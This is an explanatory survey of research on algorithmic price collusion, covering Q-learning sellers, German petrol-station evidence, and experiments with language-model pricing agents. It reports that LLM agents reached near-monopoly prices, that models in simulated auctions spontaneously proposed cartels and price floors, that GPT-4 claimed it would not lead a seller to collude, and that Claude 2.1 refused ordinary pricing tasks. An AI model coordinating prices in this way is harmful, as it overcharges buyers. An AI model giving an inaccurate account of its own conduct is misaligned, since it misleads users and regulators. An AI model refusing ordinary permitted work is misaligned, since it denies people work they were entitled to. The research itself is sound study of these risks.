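
In 2020, Calvano and colleagues trained pricing algorithms that learned something close to conditional cooperation without being programmed to cooperate. The algorithms had access to each other's past prices but not each other's code. After long training, they charged well above the competitive price and cut their prices when a rival undercut them. Economists disagree about whether real pricing software would do the same. The closest evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations.

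### How a Q-learner chooses a price

Calvano and colleagues used *Q-learning*, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for every situation it can face and a column for every price it can charge. Each entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing the best prices afterwards.

In the experiment, each seller could choose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The algorithm remembered only the two prices from the previous round. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 situations and, with 15 possible prices in each, a table of 3,375 entries.

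In each round, the algorithm either charges the price with the highest entry in the current row or tries a random price. It then corrects the entry for the price it charged:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit this round + δ × best entry in the next row)

The learning rate α determines how far one experience shifts the estimate, and δ is the discount factor, again 0.95.

Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 in the last round, and seller 1 now tries 1.62, which its table values at 6.40. It earns 0.355, more than the 0.323 it would have earned at 1.78. But the next row describes a market in which seller 1 has just undercut its rival. If the rival tends to respond with a cut of its own, the best entry in that row might be only 6.10. With α at 0.15, the entry for undercutting falls to

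0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 6.10) ≈ 6.36

even though undercutting was profitable in that round. The algorithm can learn in this way that undercutting leads to trouble, without any model of its rival.

At first, the algorithms chose all prices at random. In the version that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, about two-thirds of prices were still random after 100,000 rounds, and about 2% after a million. Training ended when each algorithm's preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, which typically took between 400,000 and several million rounds. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which experimentation fades.

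### What happened after a price cut

Calvano and colleagues measure success by the *profit gain*, the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers close. It averaged between 70% and 90% across the 10,000 combinations, and it was 85% in the version they examine most closely. In the running market, a profit gain of 85% means that each seller earns about 0.32 instead of the competitive 0.223. Each would earn this if both charged about 1.77, which is only 65% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. Consumer surplus would fall from 0.715 to about 0.45.

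Algorithms that couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't react to undercutting, earned little more than the competitive profit. When the algorithms were less patient, with δ at only 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could have come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest permitted one.

To see what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained algorithm to undercut the other for a single round, then let both follow their learned strategies again. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. The undercutter, now setting its own price again, charged slightly more than 1.54. It gained about 0.03 in the first round and lost more than twice as much in the second. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. Undercutting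 was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and from a starting price of 1.78 it reduced the undercutter's total discounted profit by 3–4% on average.

Calvano and colleagues call this response punishment. Dorner distinguishes punishment that costs the punisher money from a price cut that is the most profitable reply to a cheaper rival. By that standard, the response was mild. If the undercutter charges about 1.56 in the second round, the rival's most profitable price is about 1.51, so the rival gives up no profit by cutting to 1.54. The rival's earlier restraint is better evidence of collusion. It could have earned more in any single round by dropping from 1.78 to about 1.61, but it cut its price only after the other seller did. A later audit of Q-learners tests more strictly whether retaliation keeps their prices high.

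The rule a trained algorithm learns resembles the pricing rules that Lamba and Zhuk's sellers choose deliberately. Neither is a conditional code in the strict sense, because it depends on the rival's prices and not on the rival's code. An algorithm would treat a rival that charged 1.78 by accident the same as one committed to the cartel.

Collusion weakened in harder conditions but didn't disappear. The profit gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. It fell below 60% when one seller entered and left the market at random, and undercutting then became profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases. A follow-up by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, found that Q-learners could also learn to collude when they couldn't monitor each other perfectly. Low prices set off price wars, so a fall in demand could trigger one even if no seller had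 cheated. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* simulated sellers that take turns setting prices, and found collusive equilibria when there were few possible prices. With more possible prices, the algorithms increasingly settled into price cycles that were still above the competitive level.

### Hundreds of thousands of rounds

The most damaging objection, made in *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2026), is that Q-learning can learn to collude only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective.

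With a discount factor of 0.95, a profit 100 rounds away is worth about 0.6% of the same profit today. Training took 850,000 rounds on average in the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tested, so profits earned after training are worth practically nothing to a firm deciding whether to start using the algorithm.

Shorter rounds don't solve the problem, because even with a new price every five minutes, 850,000 rounds take about eight years. A discount factor of 0.95 would also mean that the firm cares very little about profits five hours away. A realistic discount factor for five-minute rounds would be almost exactly 1, but Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that Q-learning works badly with discount factors that close to 1, and the profit gain begins to fall.

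Experimentation is also expensive, because a seller that charges random prices gives up profit it could have earned by using what it already knows. The profits that Calvano and colleagues report were earned after training, so they exclude this cost.

Calvano and colleagues reply that, long before training ends, the algorithms' profits rise above what random experimentation would produce, so some collusion may appear early. A firm could also train its algorithm in a simulated market first, where a full session takes a few seconds of computing time. Q-learning is slow by design because it corrects only one entry per round, and more advanced algorithms could correct many neighbouring entries at once. Calvano and colleagues chose Q-learning partly because its few settings have a clear economic meaning, and they leave open how fast more advanced algorithms would learn.

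The second reply is the most practical, but it assumes that an algorithm trained in a simulation can collude with an unfamiliar competitor in the real market.

### Strangers and mismatched software

When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new rivals and turned off random experimentation, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. Each algorithm had learned to cooperate with one particular rival, and little of that cooperation carried over to new ones.

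Learned collusion therefore has a weakness similar to that of the copy-matching code, which fails when the two texts differ. Unlike proof-based programs, which can cooperate with an unfamiliar program at the first meeting, these algorithms need further training. Their profits did recover in less than a tenth of the original training time, though to a somewhat lower level. If the original training took 850,000 rounds, a tenth of that would still take almost ten months at five minutes a round.

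*Artificial Collusion* points out that even in the original pairs, both competitors are committed to the same Q-learning algorithm and start it at the same moment, with the same settings and the same set of possible prices. The paper argues that this much synchronisation seems to require an explicit cartel agreement. It also reports that the first alternative pricing rule tested outperformed the Q-learner, which gives each firm a reason to use a different rule.

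Firms differ in their pricing technology. Brown and MacKay found price gaps of about 30% for the same products between online retailers with different technology, which they consider inconsistent with the usual assumption that online sellers all set prices in much the same way. Calvano and colleagues accept that collusion may be easier between algorithms of the same type and call for more research on mixed pairs. But firms can synchronise their algorithms without an agreement, since two firms that buy the same product from the same software company may end up with the same algorithm, default settings and perhaps even simulated training market.

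Den Boer and colleagues conclude that competition agencies have no reason yet to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, apart from software that carries out a cartel agreement or is programmed to collude. Calvano and colleagues argue in a policy article that algorithmic collusion is a real risk whose seriousness is hard to assess. For the algorithm in the 2020 experiment, the sceptics have the stronger case, since a firm would have little reason to adopt it and wait for it to learn. But their case depends largely on how slowly that one method learns, and would be much weaker for a faster one.

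### Algorithms that never discover that undercutting pays

High prices in a simulation may also come from poor learning. *The impact of artificial intelligence design on pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2024) compares two ways of updating an algorithm's estimates. In *asynchronous* learning, the algorithm learns only about the price it charged, as in the Q-learning described above. In *synchronous* learning, it also works out what it would have earned at every other price.

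The difference is clearest for algorithms that give no weight to future profits. Retaliation can't deter such an algorithm, so it should undercut its rivals whenever that raises its immediate profit. Prices do become competitive with perfect synchronous learning, but they can end up close to the monopoly level with asynchronous learning.

The example market shows how this could happen. Suppose an asynchronous learner first tries 1.66 when its rival charges 1.47. It earns 0.194 and records 1.66 as a poor choice. Later, it earns 0.337 when both sellers charge 1.93. If it has mostly stopped experimenting by then, it may never learn that 1.66 would now earn 0.41. A synchronous learner would calculate this after one round at 1.93 and cut its price.

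This seems to conflict with Calvano and colleagues' finding that impatient algorithms priced almost competitively. Their learners were also asynchronous, but the amount of experimentation may explain the difference. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) summarises Banchio and Mantegazza's analysis, which shows that short-sighted learners may settle on non-competitive prices if they don't experiment enough.

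Better software would benefit buyers in this case, because an algorithm that understood demand would undercut. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found in an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), that building simple economic reasoning into asynchronous algorithms significantly changed their prices. Better software would not necessarily help buyers when algorithms retaliate, because a seller that correctly predicts a price war has a good reason to keep its price high.

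### Two sellers who each believe the other will follow

Cho and Williams tried to rule out every way firms could collude. Their two firms don't communicate or agree on anything, care only about profit in the current round, and can't carry out strategies that depend on a long history. Prices still rise repeatedly to about the cartel level.

Each firm considers two theories about its rival. Either the rival charges a fixed price whatever the firm does, or the rival's price is a + b × the firm's own price. The firm works out its best price under each theory, weights the theories by how well they have fitted the data, and updates its estimates as new prices come in. Small independent shocks also push each firm's price up or down.

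The model has linear demand and no production costs. Suppose each firm sells 3 − 2 × its own price + 1 × its rival's price. The competitive price is then 1.00 and the cartel price 1.50. Under the second theory, the firm's best price is

(3 + a) / (2 × (2 − b))

and so depends heavily on how closely it expects its rival to follow:

| What the firm believes its rival will charge | The firm's best price |
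|---|---|
| 1.00, whatever the firm does | 1.00 |
| 0.50 plus half the firm's own price | 1.17 |
| The same as the firm | 1.50 |

Most of the time, the shocks are unrelated and prices stay near 1.00. Occasionally, both firms' prices happen to move up and down together for a while. Each firm then estimates a higher b and raises its price, expecting the other to follow. Because both do this at once, the data appear to confirm their belief, and they raise prices again. If a firm believes its rival will match its price exactly, it charges the cartel price.

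Near the cartel price, this feedback stops. The shocks become unrelated again, each firm loses confidence that the other is following it, and the firms undercut each other until prices return to the competitive level. The decline looks like a price war, although neither firm is punishing the other.

Neither seller in this market has a rule that rewards the other for high prices, but prices rise for a time because each believes that the other has one. Cho and Williams conclude that coordinated price increases by algorithms can't alone serve as evidence of collusion and must be backed by something more, such as inside information about the algorithms. They note that Calvano and colleagues attribute similar patterns to punishment.

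Calvano and colleagues' evidence is stronger than a price pattern alone, however, because they forced a price cut and observed the response. In Cho and Williams's model, the rival would not retaliate promptly, since a cut could affect the rival's price only by changing its estimates. The model therefore casts more doubt on inferences from market data, where nobody can force a seller to cut its price, than on the 2020 experiment. The model is also limited, because its high-price episodes disappear as the number of firms increases.

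*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) also reports that strategies without explicit threats led to near-monopoly prices, and suggests widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to include such strategies. The welfare test for collusion against a third party already covers them.

### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Harrington (2024) explains that such software appeals to petrol retailers because stations may change prices several times a day, often in cycles of sharp rises and gradual falls. He names a2i Systems as a supplier whose software German stations adopted widely.

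In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied how stations' margins changed, a margin being the difference between what a station charges and what it pays for fuel. They didn't know which stations had adopted the software or when, so they looked for *structural breaks*, points at which a station's pricing changed abruptly in ways characteristic of algorithmic pricing. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method, though some stations may still be misclassified.

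Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might adopt the software in response to changes in its local market. If its margins were already about to rise, the comparison would overstate the software's effect. Assad and colleagues address this by using adoption at the brand's headquarters as an *instrument*, something that affects whether a station adopts but should otherwise have no connection with its margins. A brand's decision makes adoption more likely at all its stations, whatever the local conditions. The method would fail if brands that adopted the software also changed something else that affected margins, such as their general pricing policy.

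The effect depended on the local competition. The percentages below come from the 2020 working paper by Assad and her co-authors, not from the published article:

| Local market | Change in margins after adoption |
|---|---|
| One station (monopoly) | No increase |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |
| All stations, on average | +9%, only where there was competition |

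A 2023 version, which Harrington quotes, extends the pattern to markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

A 28% rise in the margin is much smaller than a 28% rise in the price. In the running example, where the competitive margin is 0.47, a 28% higher margin would raise the price from 1.47 to about 1.60, or 29% of the way to the monopoly price. The simulated Q-learners got about 65% of the way. The comparison is only illustrative, because petrol stations don't face the same demand as the simulated sellers.

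The pattern rules out some innocent explanations. If the software raised margins by predicting demand better, a station without competitors should have benefited too, as should a single adopter in a two-station market. The lack of any effect with one adopter is also hard to reconcile, at least in this market, with Brown and MacKay's theory that one fast seller is enough to raise prices. Margins rose when two programs faced each other but not when one program faced a human. Mutual conditioning, in which each program's price depends on how the other behaves, would produce exactly this pattern, and no other field evidence described here comes as close to showing it.

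Conditioning requires two programs, but so does Cho and Williams's explanation, in which firms' mistaken beliefs grow only when both are learning from the same prices. Assad and colleagues could see the stations' prices but not their code, so they couldn't tell from margins alone whether a station would have lost money by undercutting. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, say only that adoption may have softened competition.

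Margins may also have risen because rival stations shared a software supplier. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a separate discussion of the same research, Clark and Ershov (2023) mention collusion among the adopters of one company's software. Two neighbouring stations that both use a2i's product might be following that company's pricing policy without either program having learned to respond to the other. Records of each station's supplier would help to separate the two explanations. If margins rose just as much where rivals had bought from different suppliers, a common pricing policy could not fully explain the increase.

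## Language models that set prices, with and without a way to talk

Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed about 850,000 rounds of training. A language model has already been trained on text about prices and competitors, so a firm can use it without training it further. Fish and colleagues placed agents based on GPT-4 in the same two-seller market and found prices well above the competitive level within 300 rounds. If the sellers set a new price every five minutes, 300 rounds would take 25 hours, compared with about eight years for 850,000.

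Several newer models have since set high prices. It is less clear how much of this is collusion, because some of them also set badly wrong prices when they have nothing to gain from cooperating.

### Agents that keep notes

Each round, each seller's agent makes a fresh call to GPT-4 (version 0613). The model remembers nothing between calls, so the prompt supplies everything it needs:

- an instruction that sets its goal;
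- the unit cost, and a price that no customer would exceed;
- both sellers' prices, and its own sales and profit, for up to 100 past rounds;
- two files, one of plans and one of insights, that it wrote in the previous round.

The model writes down its thoughts, rewrites both files and sets a price. It doesn't know the demand formula, and the prompt doesn't reveal that the rival is also a program. The two agents can communicate only through their prices.

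Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 after testing five models in a market with a single seller, where only GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three runs. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, and once explained that pricing advice could take advantage of consumers. In a further test, a GPT-4 monopolist found the right price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the experimenters erased both files of notes between rounds.

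### Two prompts that differ by a few lines

In the main experiment, Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both tell the agent to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore many pricing strategies. The *profit prompt* also warns the agent not to take actions that undermine profitability. The *undercutting prompt* instead allows risky or aggressive experiments, points out that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales, and advises the agent to settle on a strategy only when it is confident that strategy is the most profitable. Neither prompt mentions cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

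Each prompt was tested in 21 runs in December 2023 and January 2024, with both sellers using the same prompt. Over the last 50 rounds, prices under both prompts were above the competitive price of 1.47. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69 and each seller earned 0.286 per potential buyer, 55% of the way from competitive to monopoly profit. If both sellers charged 1.69, consumer surplus would fall from 0.715 to about 0.52. With the profit prompt, prices were higher still, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits were close to a monopolist's.

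The undercutting prompt gives the agent a fact about demand that the profit prompt leaves out, but this probably doesn't explain the difference. When Fish and colleagues asked agents given either prompt whether pricing below the competitor typically sells more, all answered yes.

They also had agents with different prompts compete. The agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than its rival, although pairs that shared the profit prompt earned more than pairs that shared the undercutting prompt. Choosing a prompt may therefore also be a prisoner's dilemma. The agent with the profit prompt charged less against this rival than against another agent with the same prompt, so its behavior depended on its rival's.

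Each agent's prompt is its code, but nothing in either prompt is conditional on the rival. Any conditional conduct comes from the model, so a regulator or competitor could not find it by reading the prompt. Asking the model doesn't help much either. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller to collude, and it said it would not. A merchant could get that answer, use the profit prompt in good faith and still end up charging close to the monopoly price.

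The main result held when demand fluctuated and when one seller's product was better than the other's. In March and April 2025, Fish and colleagues tried to make GPT-4 less patient by adding a statement to the undercutting prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price barely changed (1.685 compared with 1.689), and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans.

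In February 2026, they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. Average profit was 0.272, but two sellers that both charged 1.79 throughout would earn 0.325 each, so prices must have varied a good deal between sellers, rounds or runs. The newer model still overcharged buyers, but it was worse than GPT-4 at profiting from it.

### Fear of a price war

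Fish and colleagues looked in the agents' plans for their reasons. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and a text classifier labeled 221 of these as expressing a wish to avoid one. About 60% of those 221 came from agents with the profit prompt.

An agent's stated reason for a price may not be the real one, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the sentences in its plans affect the prices it sets. They returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 such trials, prices were on average 0.039 higher than in the original runs, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The experimenters erased the old notes in both cases, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite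 directions.

The sentences therefore influence prices, but they are rare, at about one in 370. The trials also covered only rounds 2 to 13, long before the rounds Fish and colleagues used to measure final prices. The effect was larger for agents with the undercutting prompt (0.058) than for those with the profit prompt (0.020). Fish and colleagues suggest that the profit prompt already inclines the model to avoid price wars, even when its plans don't mention them.

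Fear of a price war would be justified only if the rival retaliated. In the later rounds, when one seller's price was 0.10 lower, a rival with the profit prompt charged about 0.01 less in the next round, and a rival with the undercutting prompt charged about 0.002 less. The agents also adjusted their prices gradually, so a lasting price cut would lead to a larger response over time. Fish and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with rewards and punishments.

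The rival's reaction looks too weak to deter anyone from cutting prices. By these estimates, a rival with the profit prompt would eventually match about a fifth of a permanent cut. If a seller cut its price from 1.93 to 1.66, its rival would drop only to about 1.87, and the seller's profit would rise from 0.337 to 0.39. However, the estimates come from ordinary price fluctuations, and a large, deliberate cut might provoke a stronger reaction.

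### The same pattern in an auction

In March 2024, Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid against each other 300 times for an item that was worth the same to both. The higher bidder won and paid its bid. If the auction were held only once, both agents would bid the item's full value in equilibrium, and the auctioneer would receive all of that value.

The two prompts again differed by one remark. With the remark that lower bids mean higher profits for the winner, each agent earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, so the auctioneer lost about 23% of its revenue. With the remark that higher bids are more likely to win, each earned 0.6%. Unlike the smart-contract bidders, these agents had no way to commit themselves.

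### Differences between the sellers

Two competing firms are unlikely to run the same model with the same settings. Keppo and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. Their agents run on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and the prompt states a discount factor. Each condition had ten runs, which ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The 2026 version of the paper gives these results for two sellers:

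| Sellers | Price | Rise above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient (δ = 0.95) | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both short-sighted (δ = 0) | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| 32B model and 14B model | 1.78 | 21% |
| 32B model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| 32B model and a Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |

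With no reason to care about the future, the short-sighted pair sets almost exactly the competitive price, so the patient pair's 1.80 isn't due to the model being unable to compete. This result also suggests why Fish and colleagues' remark about earlier profit had no effect. The remark expressed only a vague preference, which is much weaker than an instruction to ignore the future.

When only one seller could see its rival's prices, the price rise nearly disappeared, and what remained may not have been cooperation. In a typical run, the uninformed seller stayed at 1.60 and the informed seller settled at 1.55. The most profitable response to a price of 1.60 is about 1.53, so the informed seller was doing little more than taking advantage of a rival that charged too much.

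Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made little difference to the price, though the pair took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as a leader that held its price steady until the smaller one followed. But both models come from the same DeepSeek series and had the same instructions, so they differ less than would the models of two firms that buy from different developers.

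No pairing of a language model with a Q-learner ever settled. Keppo and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the two kinds of algorithm, because the Q-learner can't interpret the language model's attempts to keep prices stable. But unfamiliarity alone may explain it, since Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners also lost most of their collusion when paired with an unfamiliar Q-learner. The price figures for these pairs are also low partly because they are the lower of the two prices in the last round.

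### Two to five sellers

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient sellers. They measured every price rise against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is lower with more sellers, so the table below adds the correct benchmark for each number of sellers, calculated from the same demand formula.

| Sellers | Price | Rise above 1.47 | Competitive price | Rise above competitive price | Monopoly price |
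|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 1.93 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 2.10 |

Three sellers charged more than two sellers did, and took only slightly longer to settle on a price (208 rounds instead of 195). The three charged exactly the monopoly price, 2.00. Since that is also a round number, they may have chosen it without working out that it was the most profitable.

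With four sellers, prices took 542 rounds to settle, and with five they never did. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion becomes fragile as the number of sellers grows, in line with standard theory. That holds for the step from three sellers to five, but the 3% figure overstates how close a fifth seller brought prices to the competitive level. The rise was 15% against the right benchmark, again using the lowest of the five sellers' prices in the last round.

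### Prices too high even for a cartel

Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the two-seller experiments with GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, running each five times. Two patient agents settled at a price of 2.31, well above the monopoly price. At 2.31, 64% of potential buyers buy nothing, and each seller earns 0.239, barely more than the 0.223 it would earn under competition. Buyers lose far more than they would under a cartel that charged the monopoly price.

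Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one lowered the price to 2.00, and hiding one agent's data from the other lowered it to 2.09. Keppo and colleagues count both as weaker collusion. But two sellers charging 2.00 earn about 0.333 each, so the difference in patience would have moved them close to the maximum joint profit.

GPT-5-mini also failed the check that the DeepSeek model passed. Two short-sighted agents settled at 1.05, just above cost, where each earned 0.023. Either could have more than tripled its profit in that round by raising its price to about 1.33. A model that misses the competitive price by this much, despite every incentive to find it, may also charge too much for reasons unrelated to cooperation.

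### When the sellers can talk

Sellers could use messages to settle on one of the many prices they could sustain, a choice the folk theorem leaves open. Unlike a conditional code, a message doesn't bind its sender, so an agent that promises to charge 70 can still charge 69.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, describes simulated auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all of them language models. The simulations used 13 models that were current in mid-2025. In each of eight rounds, the traders submitted sealed offers, and each matched buyer and seller traded at the midpoint of their two offers. Every agent aimed to maximise its total profit and could send messages or stay silent. The prompts contained no hint of coordination.

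Agents built on every model proposed cartels. They suggested minimum prices, urged one another not to undercut, and arranged to take turns making the most profitable trade. OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the models tested, read the logs and rated the illegality of each agent's conduct from 0 to 10. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 75% for Grok 4 to 19% for Grok 3, with DeepSeek R1 at 71%, o3 at 51%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 39%, Claude Opus 4 at 36%, and GPT-4o at 23%.

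The messages leave little doubt that these models will propose price-fixing without being prompted to. The scores are weaker evidence, since they come from a single model that was also one of the contestants. They also measure the agents' conduct, not how much more the buyers paid.

Some high scores are debatable. When sellers couldn't message each other, some made arrangements with buyers instead. For example, Claude Opus 4 agreed with a buyer that it would ask 40 and the buyer would bid 64, so that they would trade at 52. The buyer is a party to this deal, and the possible victims are the other traders who lost the chance to make that trade. Under the welfare test, the deal is collusion only if it left those traders worse off than competition would have.

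*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) studied sellers that could chat and were pressed for higher margins by a simulated chief executive. In a *double auction*, the format most stock exchanges use, buyers and sellers both post offers, and a trade takes place when two offers meet. Monitoring combined with limits on messages reduced coordination. This is consistent with chat having helped the sellers, but the effects of the two measures can't be separated.

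*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, October 2026) reports a small pilot of this market with GPT-6-Luna. It had five buyers and five sellers, with both the chat channel and the pressure for margins. In all five sessions, the sellers asked the same price as one another in every simulated hour. But the price was clearly above the competitive level of $90 in only one session, at $97.13. In the others it was between $86.68 and $90.50.

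The pilot provides little evidence about what chat or pressure contributed. After 20 hours, Cahyono removed the pressure in some continuations, and in one of them also wiped the sellers' memory and chat. The price did not change in any of them. Sellers without a memory read the public record of trades and matched the prices in it. Each seller had only one lot to sell per hour, so none could gain by undercutting, and nothing in the market pushed the price towards $90.

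### Traders that fail to compete

Agrawal and co-authors saw signs of collusion in prices above the competitive level and in sellers' habit of lowering their offers one cent at a time when trade had stalled. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, question both signs. Their double auction follows a 1962 experiment in which the economist Vernon Smith showed that human traders who know only their own values soon reach the competitive price.

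In the new version, 11 buyers and 11 sellers trade for five rounds. They see one another's offers but have no chat channel. The competitive outcome is six trades per round at $2.00. Each model had ten runs, and the fifth round ended as follows:

| Traders | Average price | Spread of prices around $2.00 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
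| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| Smith's human traders | $2.03 | 3.5% | – |

None of the models fully reached the competitive outcome. Gemini's prices were too high in every round after the first, which might have been interpreted as collusion among sellers in another study. GPT-5.4's prices were below $2.00 in three of the five rounds, so the errors didn't always favour sellers. Most changes to offers were one cent, which Agrawal and co-authors had counted as suspicious. GPT-5.4 agents often spent the whole round making such small changes and completed only two to four of the six trades.

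Struski and colleagues conclude that high prices aren't clear evidence of collusion unless the same models would reach the competitive price without colluding. GPT-5-mini's results in the two-seller market support this point, but it applies less to the DeepSeek model, whose short-sighted agents did reach the competitive price. Struski and colleagues also acknowledge that their traders might converge given more time.

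### Replacing one of the sellers

Cahyono's main study concerns agents that check each other's work, but he also ran a pilot of Fish and colleagues' two-seller market, again with GPT-6-Luna. The pilot used the profit prompt and the same kind of notes. He counted a market as collusive once both sellers had charged between about 1.70 and 2.31 in two rounds. Three of the five markets met this condition within 30 rounds. In the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly level.

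Cahyono then continued the three collusive markets for ten more rounds, either keeping both sellers or replacing one or both with fresh agents. Prices were in the collusive range in all 30 rounds with both original sellers, in 9 of 30 with one, and in 1 of 30 with neither.

Replacing a seller ended the collusion but did not restore competition. Prices left the range by going up, so buyers were no better off. New agents opened near the highest price that the prompt said any customer would pay. In Fish and colleagues' version, that ceiling is about 4.50, at which fewer than one potential buyer in 10,000 would buy.

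Cahyono considers neither market pilot a usable test of whether collusion persists, because a fresh agent doesn't start from the competitive price. This is also another possible explanation for some of the earlier results. An agent that starts far too high, lowers its price and stops once profits look good will end up above 1.47 without cooperating with anyone. Researchers can't distinguish this from collusion by final prices alone, but they could by looking at how a rival responds to a price cut.

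## A test of whether anyone punishes the seller who undercuts

If two sellers both charge 1.81, the price alone doesn't show whether one seller's restraint depends on the other's. Each may be ready to retaliate against a price cut, or each may charge 1.81 whatever its rival does. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tell these cases apart by copying a running market, forcing one seller to undercut the other in the copy, and comparing how the other seller behaves in the two versions. Most of the language models they tested did not punish the undercutter, even when prices were high.

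*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes the opposite problem, profitable coordination in which each seller's prices look competitive when examined on their own. Tran and Yu's test checks only whether anyone enforces a high price.

### A price cut in a copy of the market

The main test has four steps:

1. Two agents set prices for many rounds, and the experimenters save the state of the market.
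2. They copy the market, including both agents' histories and notes. Both versions use the same random numbers, so they should continue identically if nothing else changes.
3. In the copy, they replace one seller's price for a single round. The new price is either 10% below its old one or its most profitable reply to the rival's price.
4. Both versions continue, and the experimenters compare the rival's prices.

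In Tran and Yu's example, both sellers charge 1.81 and the experimenters force one to cut its price to 1.63. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, and its response is 1. If it charges 1.81 in both, its response is 0.

According to the demand formula, the cut raises the undercutter's profit from 0.328 to 0.367 for one round. If the rival matches the cut a round later, when the undercutter has returned to a price of 1.81, the undercutter's profit falls to 0.230. At a discount factor of 0.95, the cut is unprofitable because the gain of 0.039 is smaller than the discounted loss of 0.093.

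Even a seller with no interest in collusion would lower its price somewhat in response to a rival's cut. When the rival drops from 1.81 to 1.63, the seller's most profitable price for the current round falls from about 1.62 to 1.54, a drop 0.43 times the size of the rival's. With a response of this size, the undercutter would roughly break even. Tran and Yu therefore look for a response significantly above this baseline, along with evidence that undercutting is unprofitable. They count such a response as enforcement whatever rule produces it, so a seller that mechanically copies its rival's price can enforce a cartel.

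### Ruling out habits and false alarms

*Placebos* are agents that have no reason to collude, such as a model told that only the current round's profit counts. When a rival cut its price, the open model Qwen3-32B cut its own by 0.51 times as much, which is above the baseline. But it cut by almost as much (0.48) when told that only the current round counted, so Tran and Yu didn't count this as punishment.

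*Changes of scale* multiply every amount of money by ten. The competitive price becomes 14.73 and the monopoly price 19.25. Every equilibrium keeps its position relative to these prices, but a price set by a fixed rule may not. An agent that always adds 0.50 to its cost charges 1.50 in the original market, close to the competitive price, but 10.50 in the rescaled one, far below it. Another open model, Mistral-7B, priced 75% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level at the original scale but only 9% of the way at ten times the scale, so its high prices depended on the size of the numbers. A rule such as "charge twice the cost" also passes this test, so passing doesn't prove that an agent has a strategy.

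*Known punishers* test whether the method can detect punishment. Tran and Yu instructed Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and answer any price cut with a round at the competitive price. Its response was 1.72 times the size of the cut, and the undercutter lost money.

### Q-learners punish one cut but not a better plan

When a rival cut its price, Q-learners in the pricing game cut theirs by 1.3 times as much, and undercutting lost money. This agrees with Calvano and colleagues' original experiment. But the Q-learners also cut their prices after a rival raised its price, by about 1.26 times the rise, which a seller defending a cartel has little reason to do.

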